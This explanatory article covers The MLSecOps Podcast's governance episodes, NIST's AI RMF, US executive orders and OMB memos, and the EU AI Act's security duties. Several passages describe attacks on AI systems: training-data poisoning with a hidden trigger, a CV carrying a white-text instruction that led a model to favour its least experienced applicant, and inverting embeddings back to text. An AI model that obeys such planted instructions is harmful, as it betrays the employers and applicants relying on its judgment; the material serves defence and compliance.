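# Charlie McCarthy and the MLSecOps Podcast on AI governance and regulation

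## Who is Charlie McCarthy, and which podcast episodes deal with governance?

Charlie McCarthy is a marketing and AI consultant in Seattle who previously ran the MLSecOps community at Protect AI, a company that made security products for AI systems. MLSecOps, short for machine learning security operations, means building security checks into every stage of making and running a machine learning system. McCarthy was one of several hosts of the community's podcast, *The MLSecOps Podcast*. Most episodes were about attacks on AI systems and ways to stop them. Fewer were about governance, meaning the rules an organization sets for its own use of AI and the rules that governments set for it.

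Protect AI's *The MLSecOps Podcast* has 58 episodes on Apple Podcasts, which gives its active years as 2023 to 2025. Its hosts and guests were therefore discussing three government measures on AI while they were new or still in draft. The US standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024.

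### McCarthy's career

Protect AI launched the website MLSecOps.com on 30 March 2023, with a weekly podcast, learning resources, events and a Slack group (Protect AI, 2023). The launch announcement lists McCarthy as a press contact and "Program and Community Manager". As "MLSecOps Community Leader", McCarthy introduced *AI/ML Security in Retrospect*, the recap of *The MLSecOps Podcast*'s first season. McCarthy also opened the third season in September 2024 by interviewing Sander Schulhoff, who runs the prompting course Learn Prompting. By the 2025 RSA security conference, a colleague, Madi Vorbrich, had taken over the title of MLSecOps Community Manager, according to Protect AI's episode list for the podcast.

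Palo Alto Networks (2025), a large cybersecurity company, announced on 28 April 2025 that it had agreed to buy Protect AI, and it completed the purchase on 22 July. It moved Protect AI's technology and staff into its AI security product, Prisma AIRS, and made Protect AI's chief executive, Ian Swanson, a vice president.

There is less evidence about McCarthy's own move. Happenstance's *Charlie McCarthy*, an online profile, lists program lead roles at Palo Alto Networks, a past job at Amazon's cloud business AWS, and McCarthy's present consultancy, McCarthy Group. The profile's summary appears to be software-written, and Palo Alto Networks' announcement of the completed purchase does not name McCarthy. McCarthy probably did hold a job at Palo Alto Networks, but its dates and duties are unclear. The profile also credits McCarthy with an April 2025 Protect AI blog post on tools for Secure by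 Design AI systems. Secure by Design is the principle, promoted by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, that makers should take responsibility for security from the start of product design.

### MLSecOps and its five subject areas

At the launch, Protect AI divided the field into five subjects: vulnerabilities in the machine learning supply chain; model provenance; governance, risk and compliance (GRC); trusted AI, which covers bias, fairness and explainability; and adversarial machine learning. Swanson discussed all five on another security podcast, The Secure Developer, in the episode *The Five Pillars Of MLSecOps With Ian Swanson*, which dates from when the EU AI Act was still a draft.

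Swanson's case for a new name starts from DevSecOps, the practice of building security into ordinary software development. Programmers write ordinary software to a set of requirements, and it should keep working as long as those requirements stay the same. A machine learning model is built from a dataset, so its answers can go wrong when the data it receives in use drift away from that dataset, even if nobody has changed the code. Data scientists also tend to experiment on live systems connected to sensitive data and to install open-source packages before they check in any code that a security team could review. Diana Kelley, Protect AI's chief information security officer, described MLSecOps as a framework for building security into the whole life of an AI system. She argued that traditional software security cannot fully deal with threats such as model tampering.

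The AI supply chain is the data, models and software that an organization takes from outside to build its own systems. Swanson gave the example of MLflow, a popular open-source tool for managing models. It had a flaw, rated 10 out of 10 for severity, that an attacker could use to steal models or inject code. Model provenance is the record of who built a model, from which data and with what software. Swanson described a healthcare organization where an insider took sensitive data while building models. Nobody had kept provenance records, so the organization was slow to notice and could not replay what the insider had done. Swanson thought the attacks studied in adversarial machine learning, which make a model err, were a problem for somewhat later. Swanson also saw companies' legal teams taking a growing part in trusted AI.

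GRC covers how an organization sets rules, manages risks and shows that it meets its obligations. Swanson argued that GRC in ordinary software is mostly about rules and terms, while in machine learning it is about use and impact, meaning who a model's decisions affect and how the model reaches them. Swanson said GRC depends on the two earlier subjects, supply chain visibility and provenance. A company that cannot see its supply chain does not know what it has, and without provenance it cannot audit what it has, so it cannot apply the policies it writes. The advice to a security chief was to follow the coming regulations, turn them into definitions, policies and training, and record every model in the company, including ones that a team may have deployed ten years ago and whose builders may have left.

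Swanson had a commercial interest in this view, since Protect AI's product was built around such a record, a "bill of materials" for machine learning. Omar Khawaja, a security executive at the data company Databricks, expressed a similar view in an episode excerpted in the Season 2 finale of The MLSecOps Podcast. He recalled that security teams used to treat asset tracking as something nice to have for regulators and auditors, and never had time for it. With AI, he said, it becomes a necessity, because a team whose model starts to misbehave has to know which version of the data went into it. Khawaja also had a commercial interest, since Databricks sells data management software, but the reasoning is easy to check and does not require either company's product.

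### Frameworks, executive orders and statutes

A company that hears about "AI rules" on a podcast first needs to know whether they apply to it. NIST's AI RMF is voluntary guidance, so ignoring it breaks no law, though a customer can require a supplier to follow it by contract. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization, is voluntary in the same way, and a company can have an outside auditor certify that it meets the standard.

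An executive order is an instruction from the US president to the federal government's own agencies. It affects private companies mostly indirectly, when agencies use powers that Congress has already given them or change their purchasing terms. The next president can also cancel it with a signature, as happened to the 2023 executive order after less than fifteen months.

Like any statute, the EU AI Act binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they have agreed to it, and stays in force until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. It applies directly in all member states and carries fines. It also covers some companies outside the EU, as the Swiss lawyer David Rosenthal stressed on the show. Its duties grow with the risk of the use and are heaviest for high-risk AI systems, which are used for purposes the law lists as needing strict controls, such as hiring or credit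 scoring. A company can choose how much of the AI RMF to adopt, but it has to find out whether the EU AI Act applies to it, and a mistake can be expensive.

### The governance episodes

The table lists the episodes that are mainly about governance. Most of the dates and hosts come from the show notes for Protect AI's *The MLSecOps Podcast* and from the transcript of the Season 2 finale, which labels the speakers.

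| Date | Subject | Guest | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI bias | Cari Miller | Not named in the show notes |
| 2023 | Audits of AI systems | Shea Brown | Not named in the show notes |
| 2023 | Responsible AI | Diya Wynn | Not named in the show notes |
| 18 August 2023 | Fairness and model governance | Nick Schmidt | Not named in the show notes |
| 18 October 2023 | CISA's work and the AI RMF | Martin Stanley | Daryan Dehghanpisheh |
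| 13 February 2024 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Nick James | Chris King |
| 25 July 2024 | The EU AI Act and generative AI risk | David Rosenthal | Charlie McCarthy and Alex Bush |
| 7 November 2024 | Buying AI systems | Cari Miller | Charlie McCarthy |
| 14 February 2025 | Governance inside a company | Chris McClean | Charlie McCarthy |

McCarthy is therefore the documented host of three of the nine episodes, all from the second half of the show's run. Rosenthal's episode came out days before the EU AI Act entered into force. In *AI Governance Essentials*, Miller, who works on AI purchasing at the AI Procurement Lab, discussed topics including a White House budget office memo on how federal agencies should acquire AI. A few weeks after the 2023 executive order lapsed, McClean, who led digital ethics at the consultancy Avanade, spoke with McCarthy in *Implementing Enterprise AI Governance* (2025) about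 building ethics, risk management and security into the life cycle of an AI system.

McCarthy's colleagues hosted the other two episodes whose host is known. Dehghanpisheh, Protect AI's co-founder and president, interviewed Stanley, a CISA official then on assignment to NIST, twelve days before Biden signed the 2023 executive order on AI. King, Protect AI's head of product, interviewed James, the chief executive of WhitegloveAI, in the episode *Secure AI Implementation and Governance*.

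The four earlier episodes focus more on harm to people than on any one law. The MLSecOps Podcast's *Unpacking AI Bias* covers how people can detect that a biased system has affected them, and whether anyone can audit a system for bias. In another episode, Brown, the founder of the auditing firm BABL AI, discussed what an audit includes, when to bring in a third party, and what to do when the results are bad. In *Responsible AI*, Wynn, of AWS, defined responsible AI as a way of operating that keeps unintended impact low and benefits high. In *ML Model Fairness* (2023), Schmidt, of the fairness software company SolasAI, covered topics from accountability and ownership to monitoring deployed models. McCarthy was already managing the community that year and may well have taken part in some of these conversations. The notes to Wynn's episode refer to "the group", which suggests more than one interviewer,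 but they contain no names.

Some episodes touch on governance but are mainly about security practice, so whether to list them is a matter of judgment. In February 2024, Khawaja and Kelley discussed a risk framework from Databricks, and later that month Stanley returned as guest host for a discussion that opened with CISA's Secure by Design work. A 2025 episode covered a set of AI controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

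### How much the episodes reveal about McCarthy

The show notes are short and list a guest's background and the topics, but they seldom include what anyone argued. Those arguments are in the recordings and the transcripts on MLSecOps.com. The Season 2 finale replays some of the discussion, but it fits clips from 14 episodes into 41 minutes. Its clip from the Rosenthal episode contains one full question from McCarthy.

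That question shows why a host's words are weak evidence of the host's own views. McCarthy mentioned cost and slower innovation, then asked Rosenthal what other difficulties organizations might have with AI regulation, from the board level down. Rosenthal had just raised both points, as McCarthy acknowledged. The finale also has a clip from March 2024 in which McCarthy divides an organization's AI risks into those from AI tools that employees use and those from AI systems that the organization builds. This comes closer to a view of McCarthy's own, but McCarthy introduced it with "it sounds like", as a summary of what the guests had been saying, and used it to lead into a question about huntr, Protect AI's program for rewarding people who find flaws in AI software.

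Protect AI produced the show and used it for marketing. The notes for many episodes end with a list of the company's tools, including Radar for managing AI risk, Guardian for checking models, and huntr. The products sometimes came up in the episodes too. James recommended building security reviews, impact assessments and model tests into the release process, and added that Protect AI had several of these features. King answered by pointing to ModelScan, the company's free tool for finding malicious code in model files. The advice may be sound, but it came from a company that sold tools for following it. That concern is weaker for Stanley and Rosenthal, who had no Protect AI product to promote, although Stanley was helping NIST spread its framework and Rosenthal's law firm advises clients on compliance.

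## What did the show say about the NIST framework and the 2023 executive order?

Martin Stanley of CISA gave the show's clearest account of the NIST framework. The show covered the 2023 executive order much less, mostly by discussing a federal memo on buying AI that followed from it. The White House has since replaced that memo, but the NIST framework is still in use.

### The AI RMF's four functions

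In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to write a risk management framework for AI, and NIST held public workshops and published two drafts before the final version. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is meant for any organization that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, whatever its size or sector. The first part describes AI risks and the qualities of a trustworthy system, such as reliability, security, privacy and fairness. The second part divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern applies to the whole organization at all times, while the other three can apply to a single system at particular stages of its life.

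Suppose a retailer wants to sort customer complaints by urgency, and one of its engineers has found a free language model for the job in a public repository.

Under the NIST framework's govern function, the retailer sets its rules before anyone downloads anything. It decides who may bring in outside models, who approves them, where staff record them and who is responsible if they go wrong.

Under the map function, staff write down what the model is for and who could be harmed by its mistakes, such as a customer whose report of a dangerous product gets low priority. They also record who trained the model, on what data and under what license. Some of those answers will be unknown for a downloaded model, and staff should list these gaps as risks too.

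Measure is the testing stage. The retailer can run the model on old complaints that its staff have already ranked, count the errors, and check whether the model does worse with customers who write in a second language. Before running these tests, it has to scan the model file for malicious code. In a clip in The MLSecOps Podcast's *Season 2 Finale*, Chris King of Protect AI explained that an attacker can hide code in many models, and that this code runs as soon as someone loads the model. An accuracy test loads the model, so testing before scanning may run the attacker's code.

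Under the manage function, the retailer ranks the risks it has found and acts on them. It might reject the model, or use it only if a person also reads every complaint the model marks as minor. After launch, staff watch for errors and keep a way to switch the model off.

NIST sets no pass mark for any of this. The retailer decides how many errors it can accept, so two companies could follow the framework with the same model and reach opposite decisions. This makes the AI RMF easy to adapt, but it also makes a supplier's claim to follow it worth little unless the supplier shows its tests and limits.

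### Martin Stanley on AI risk and security risk

Stanley ran CISA's Strategic Technology Branch and was working on NIST's Trustworthy AI project when he recorded The MLSecOps Podcast's *Cybersecurity of Tomorrow* (2023). He said CISA had three interests in AI: using it in its own work, understanding how it changes what attackers can reach in the organizations CISA helps protect, and following how adversaries use it. NIST wanted help spreading its new framework and learning how it worked in practice, and CISA was already in touch with many of the organizations that might use it.

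According to Stanley, many federal agencies and large companies were looking at how to adapt the AI RMF to their own risk management. He said he could not discuss particular users, so listeners couldn't check this. It is also a modest claim, given that the framework had been out for nine months. Still, the approach is sensible. A company that already has a process for approving software or suppliers can add questions about AI to it, which is cheaper than setting up a second process and harder for staff to bypass.

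Stanley also said that the AI RMF, like MLSecOps, deals with risks specific to AI, while cybersecurity and privacy have their own regimes. Enterprise risk management, in which an organization looks at all its major risks together, connects these areas.

Data poisoning is hard to classify under that division. An attacker alters part of a model's training data so that the model learns to behave wrongly, perhaps only when a certain phrase appears. This is an AI risk because the damage is in what the model has learned, and a security risk because someone caused it on purpose.

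Guests on the show discussed this as a security problem. Omar Khawaja of Databricks called training data poisoning a supply chain attack and said he had only recently connected the two ideas. He reasoned that data is the raw material of a model, as code is of an ordinary application, so a buyer has to ask where both the model and its data came from. Ron Del Rosario, a security architect at the software company SAP, had seen developers at other companies train models on public data without vetting it, although an attacker could change that data at its source. Drew Farris, a guest on an episode about real-world attacks, suggested that someone could poison a code-writing model so that it produces software with exploitable flaws.

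In the retailer's case, imagine that an attacker has poisoned the model so that it marks any complaint about one brand of heater as minor. The security team scans the file and finds no malicious code, because the fault lies in the numbers that make up the model. The data team tests the model on old complaints and gets a good score, because hardly any of them mention the heater. Both teams have done their jobs, but the poisoned model still goes live. Even a joint team might miss the trigger, which is why a record of where the model and its data came from is so useful.

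Stanley's division is therefore a fair description of who publishes which guidance, but a poor way to divide the work. Enterprise risk management alone won't fix the problem, since executives who compare lists of risks can't spot one that neither team has listed. The AI RMF also covers security, listing "secure and resilient" among the qualities of a trustworthy system. NIST has begun to write guidance for the overlap as well. KPMG (2026) described a preliminary draft of a "Cyber AI Profile", which extends NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework to AI. NIST intends organizations to use the profile alongside the AI RMF.

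### What the 2023 executive order required on security

The official text of the order, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long, only some of which concern security. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, a summary by the law firm Brownstein, lists what President Biden asked NIST to do within 270 days. NIST had to write a generative AI companion to the AI RMF and a companion to its Secure Software Development Framework, which is guidance on writing software with fewer vulnerabilities. It also had to start work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI. NIST released the generative AI companion on 26 July 2024, the day it was due.

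These guides were voluntary. The order's direct requirements for companies were narrow, and a retailer that downloaded a small model did not have to report anything. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make developers of the most powerful models tell the government their safety test results and how they protected the models from theft.

The clearest link between The MLSecOps Podcast and the 2023 executive order is McCarthy's interview with Cari Miller. In the order, Biden directed the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to bring federal AI contracts into line with its guidance on AI risk, and OMB responded with M-24-18, the purchasing memo that Miller discussed. The interview also covered the AI Procurement Risk Management Framework, a method for buyers of AI. No title in the show's public episode list refers to the order, and Stanley's interview predates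 it.

### What M-24-18 and Miller's framework ask of buyers and vendors

OMB's 2024 memo M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, bound only federal agencies, but it affected vendors through the contracts those agencies offered them.

The buying agency had to involve officials from several fields, including purchasing, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights and law. It also had to determine whether the AI would affect people's rights or safety, because the strictest rules applied to those uses. In those cases, the agency had to run its own evaluations on data it had chosen and, as far as practicable, kept hidden from the vendor. If it could not manage the risks as OMB required, it had to stop using the system.

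A vendor of such a system could expect to provide details of the training data, including its source and quality, and to give the agency enough access and time to test the system in real conditions. Agencies were to seek contract terms requiring vendors to report serious incidents within 72 hours, or as quickly as their severity required. A vendor also could not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial AI without the agency's consent. Under its cybersecurity heading, OMB suggested that agencies ask for training logs detailed enough to reproduce or verify the training. The same passage describes data poisoning as a risk "unique to AI", so OMB too treated it as both a cybersecurity risk and an AI-specific one, the two categories Stanley had separated.

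Miller's framework is meant for a wider set of buyers. Enzai, which sells AI governance software, appears to call it "RMF PAIS" in *AI Procurement with Dr. Cari Miller*, which pairs it with standard vendor assessments and a search for red flags in vendors' claims. On another podcast, in Humans of AI's *On the Crossroads of AI and Inclusive Change with Cari Miller*, Miller was asked which questions go into the framework and began with the buyer's own situation. A tool that answers staff questions from the HR manual is low-risk and needs little scrutiny, but one that helps set salaries or evaluate call center workers needs much more because people's livelihoods may depend on it.

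Miller would then ask the vendor where it got its training data and whether it had the right to use it. The vendor should also describe its policies and its leaders' views on responsible AI. Finally, Miller would ask what kind of model the vendor had chosen and why. The vendor may have a good reason for using a model that nobody can explain, or it may have "just wanted to be fancy" when a simple statistical method would have worked.

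Miller and Gisele Waters, co-founders of the AI Procurement Lab, add earlier steps for government buyers in *AI for Government*, an episode from NASPO, the association of US state purchasing officials. They advise that, before looking at products, buyers form a team from several departments, define a real problem and check whether their organization's data is ready.

The memo and the framework both require more when the risk is higher, and both depend on a vendor that can and will answer questions. A federal agency can often insist on answers. A small firm buying from a large AI company will usually get the standard terms, and its main power is to choose another supplier. The retailer with the downloaded model has no vendor to question, so it has to find the answers itself or accept that it doesn't have them. Even M-24-18 asked vendors for details of the models inside their products only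 "to the extent" that the vendors had them, so an agency could end up with the same gaps if its supplier had built on a model from a public repository.

### The US position in late 2026

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through an order that CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* identifies as Executive Order 14148. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order (Federal Register, 2025). It also directed OMB to revise M-24-18, according to the law firm Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025).

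OMB replaced M-24-18 on 3 April 2025 with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). M-24-18's rules for uses that affect rights or safety applied from 1 December 2024, but its rules for other AI contracts covered only solicitations issued from late March 2025, less than two weeks before OMB withdrew it.

Much of the content survived. Agencies must still assemble a team from several fields, and contracts must still bar vendors from training commercial AI on non-public agency data without explicit consent. OMB also encourages agencies to try products in realistic conditions and to get documentation that lets them track performance. It now uses one category, "high-impact AI", for systems whose output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as employment, credit or safety. The preference for American-made AI is new.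 Much of the guidance survived partly because Congress had required OMB to produce guidance on AI contracts in a separate law, the Advancing American AI Act, which Trump could not revoke by executive order.

OMB added to these rules in a December 2025 memo. From 11 March 2026, federal contracts for large language models must meet requirements on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025).

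The AI RMF predates the 2023 executive order and is based on an act of Congress, so revoking the order did not cancel it. Version 1.0 is still current, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as under revision. NIST still offers the generative AI companion that Biden ordered, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a new companion on critical infrastructure. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It is not yet clear how much this will change the framework's material on harmful bias. Stanley, by then a senior adviser at NIST, was still presenting the framework in August 2025, in TechTransforms' *Securing the Future* (2025).

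On 2 June 2026, Trump signed his own order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which is mostly about models that are very good at hacking. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can choose to give the government access up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry work together to find software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. Its model-access provisions are not to be read as a licensing requirement. A commentary on Mondaq (2026) called the order a notable departure for an administration that had resisted measures it saw as slowing AI down. The order is lighter than Biden's approach in one important way, because giving access is voluntary, while Biden's reporting duty for the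 most powerful models was compulsory.

The 2026 order doesn't give ordinary companies any new duties. Hospitals and local utilities may get better security tools through it, and many companies should benefit if fixes arrive faster. The order doesn't help the retailer find out who trained the model it downloaded.

### Which of the show's advice still applies

Stanley's point that a company can build the AI RMF into its existing risk process still holds. The company should record which version it used, because NIST may publish a new one. It should keep testing for bias even if NIST removes the wording on bias, because the laws against discrimination in hiring and lending do not depend on a voluntary framework. The boundary between AI risk and security risk needs more care than Stanley's remarks suggest, and the simplest remedy is to make one person responsible for poisoning and other risks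 that fall under both.

Miller's advice has held up best because, as Miller said on Humans of AI, asking a vendor questions "doesn't take a law or regulation". A private buyer can still use the same questions as in 2024. For a company that sells AI to the US government, the interview's discussion of M-24-18 is out of date, and the relevant documents are now M-25-22 and the December 2025 memo.

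## What did the show tell organizations about the EU AI Act?

The show's main episode on the EU AI Act is McCarthy and Alex Bush's July 2024 interview with David Rosenthal. According to The MLSecOps Podcast's *Exploring Generative AI Risk Assessment and Regulatory Compliance*, Rosenthal is a partner at the Swiss law firm VISCHER and a former software developer who has worked in data and technology law for more than 25 years. He warned that the Act applies to many companies outside Europe and that company boards were learning the wrong things about AI.

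### Reach beyond Europe

Switzerland is outside the EU, but Rosenthal said his clients wanted to comply with the Act wherever it applied to them. In a clip in The MLSecOps Podcast's Season 2 finale, he gave two ways a foreign company can come under the Act. It can provide an AI product on the EU market, or it can use AI elsewhere and intentionally send the output to the EU. His example of the second was a US company whose AI tool writes letters to customers in Europe. He said the Act applies to that company whether or not it cares, and that bigger companies will care.

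The legal basis is Article 2(1)(c), which applies the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU where the system's output "is used in the Union" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work, as a US company does when it buys a letter-writing tool. Its European customers read the letters, so the output is very probably "used in the Union", although Article 2 does not explain what counts as use.

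Rosenthal's condition that the output must reach the EU intentionally is closer to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that come before the binding articles. Article 2 itself has no such condition. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024), an article in the journal Data Protection Ireland, points out that the recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, and treats the difference as material. Both wordings cover the US company, because it sends the letters to Europe on purpose. The difference matters more to the firm that made the tool. If that firm sells only in the US and doesn't know where its customers' letters go, the wording of Article 2 covers it but the recital's probably doesn't. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, not to override clear ones, so the toolmaker would take a risk by relying on the recital alone.

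### What the letter-writing company has to do

A system can be high-risk under the Act because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that falls under one of the EU safety laws in Annex I and needs an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk because it serves one of the uses in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The tool writes to customers about bills or deliveries, which meets neither condition, so it is not high-risk.

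A tool that writes letters about loans is harder to classify because the answer depends on whether it also decides who gets credit. If it does, it is high-risk. If a separate scoring system makes the decision and the tool only words the refusal, the scoring system is high-risk and the letter tool probably is not. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on such classifications, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a July 2026 client alert from the law firm Paul, Weiss.

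The Act also has transparency duties for systems that are not high-risk, in Article 50. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains who has to do what:

- Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. This only applies to a genuine two-way exchange, such as a chat, so it does not apply to a letter.
- Providers must mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it. This does apply to the letters, but the duty belongs to the firm that made the tool. A tool that only does standard editing is exempt.
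- Deployers must label AI-written text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. A private letter to a customer is not published, so the company doesn't have to label it.

The company still has a general duty under Article 4 to support AI literacy among the staff who use the tool. It must also avoid the uses that Article 5 bans, and EU data protection law may separately apply to its customer records. Rosenthal was right that the Act covers this company, but complying takes very little work. A short training course and a note on why the tool is not high-risk would cover most of it, and the note is only a sensible precaution.

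If the company in the example had built the tool itself, it would be the provider and would have to mark the letters. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

If the company started using the tool to rank job applicants in Europe, the tool would become a high-risk system. Under Article 25, a company that uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original maker normally has to help by supplying documentation, describing known failures and giving access for tests. It does not have to help if it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one, as the European Union confirmed when it amended the article in July 2026. A company therefore has reason to read the toolmaker's terms before putting an existing tool to a new use.

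### McCarthy's question about boards

When McCarthy asked about obstacles to compliance "even from the board level down", Rosenthal answered that boards and senior managers don't really understand the risks. Companies tell him that they have held a ChatGPT workshop and that their directors now know how to write prompts. He thinks directors instead need to understand security, bias and drift (the mismatch between live data and training data that Swanson described). He was surprised how little training on these topics was available in language that boards use.

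A director who has learned to write prompts can judge whether a letter from the letter-writing tool reads well, but may never ask whether the tool could follow instructions hidden in a customer's email, whether people who write in poor English get worse replies, or who checks the letters after the company changes its prices. Asking these questions takes no technical skill, but somebody has to explain to the board that such failures happen.

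The Act does little to make boards learn this. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, reduced this to taking measures that "support the development" of literacy, partly because the stricter duty burdened smaller firms. It also makes clear that a company need not guarantee any particular level of literacy for any individual. Both versions concern people who operate and use AI systems, so they probably don't cover a director who only approves the budget. A company could perhaps satisfy Article 4 with the kind of prompting workshop that Rosenthal criticized. His advice is still good, but a board would follow it mostly for its own benefit.

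### What Article 15 requires of security teams

The most important provision for people who secure machine learning systems is Article 15, which covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, providers must achieve an appropriate level of all three, maintain it throughout the system's life, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

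Robustness means coping with errors and faults, for example by having a backup. If a system keeps learning after launch, the provider also has to prevent feedback loops, such as a hiring system reinforcing its own bias by learning from the people it previously selected. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who try to change how the system behaves. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2025 legal and technical study, likewise separates adversarial from non-adversarial causes of unintended changes in a model's output. Drift belongs under robustness because nobody causes it deliberately, and a team watching only for attackers could miss it.

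Article 15 also names several kinds of attack that are specific to AI. In a system that ranks job applications, they could look like this:

- **Data poisoning:** someone alters the old applications in the training data so that the system learns to favor graduates of one college.
- **Model poisoning:** someone tampers with a ready-made model that the provider uses as a starting point.
- **Adversarial examples:** an applicant writes a CV designed to make the model err.
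- **Confidentiality attacks:** someone extracts personal details of earlier applicants.

Guests and hosts on the show had discussed attacks of the last two kinds. Oleksandr Yaremchuk, who was working on the security tool LLM Guard, described a test with three CVs. One contained an instruction to promote that applicant, written in white text that a human reader wouldn't see. The model chose that applicant, who had the least experience of the three. One test can't show how often the trick works, but it shows that an applicant can attack the system without having access to it. Adrian Wood, who maintains a public collection of attack methods, warned about embeddings, the lists of numbers that many AI systems store in place of text. He said teams approve their use without realizing that an attacker can turn them back into text. A provider that stores applications as embeddings should protect them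 as carefully as the originals.

Under Article 15, providers must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks, but they don't have to reach a set score. The voluntary AI RMF leaves the same room for judgment, but under the Act a regulator can disagree and fine the provider. Security teams should therefore record which attacks they tested, what they found and why they accepted the remaining risk.

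They will also need information from suppliers. Article 25 requires a provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its models, tools or components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Free, open-source components are exempt, except for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. A provider that downloads a small, specialized model from a public repository may therefore get no help from the model's maker, and will have to do more of the testing itself.

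### The new timetable

Article 15 does not bind anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The main reasons lawmakers gave were that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that will enforce the rules.

These are the amended dates from the official text, plus the date for general-purpose models from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

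| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans and the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking duty for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
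| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |

A company that began preparing a hiring system after hearing Rosenthal in 2024 has therefore gained sixteen months. Lawmakers left the wording of Article 15 unchanged but added a cross-reference that may save some work. A high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the relevant conditions in that law. The provider still has to deal with accuracy and robustness separately.

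Several duties that already apply involve technical work. Makers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and makers of the most capable models must also do extra testing and report incidents, as Paul, Weiss' *The EU AI Act Risk Tiers and Shifting Gears* explains. Providers of image generators can also break the bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 without intending to, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the banned images and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. Lawmakers' examples of suitable safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output.

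The later dates also leave a gap for older systems. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model went on the market, so a vendor that launches a hiring system in November 2027 could still sell the same design in 2029 without meeting Article 15. Companies that buy such a system should ask when it was first sold in the EU and write the security tests they want into the contract.

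## How does McCarthy connect governance, compliance and technical security?

In 2025 McCarthy and Diana Kelley of Protect AI wrote five articles on building secure AI systems. They argue that a company's leaders should take responsibility for the security of its AI, and that technical controls should protect each system from design to daily use. The records from this work help the company show regulators that it meets its obligations. McCarthy had raised part of this on the podcast a year earlier, in the episode about huntr, Protect AI's bug bounty program.

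### Two kinds of organizational risk

In *AI Threat Research*, The MLSecOps Podcast's huntr episode, McCarthy described two "pools" of risk, one from AI tools that employees use and one from AI systems that the organization builds itself, often on open-source parts that may contain vulnerabilities. McCarthy worded this as a summary but probably came up with the division, having asked the guests eight minutes earlier about employees who adopt AI tools, perhaps without their employer's knowledge, and about organizations that build on open-source software.

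The retailer that downloaded a model to sort complaints could face both risks. If an employee pastes complaints into a public chatbot for a summary, customers' details go to an outside company, even if the chatbot has no flaws and nobody attacks it. An attacker could also get in through the downloaded model, even if every employee follows the rules.

McCarthy did not match controls to the two risks. Most of the controls in the table come from the episode's guests or from Palo Alto Networks' *Securing AI's Front Lines*, an edition of the white paper that accompanied Kelley and McCarthy's articles. That edition has no named author, so its wording is the company's, not McCarthy's.

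| Risk | Governance controls | Technical controls |
|---|---|---|
| Employees use AI tools | A list of approved tools, rules on what data staff may enter, training | Records of who uses public AI services, software that stops sensitive data from leaving |
| The organization builds AI on open-source parts | An inventory of models and software, a named owner for each, approval before release | Scans of model files, penetration tests, limits on what each system can reach |

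The two columns depend on each other. The retailer can't enforce a ban on pasting complaints into chatbots without seeing who uses them, and software that blocks sensitive data is of little use until somebody decides which data is sensitive.

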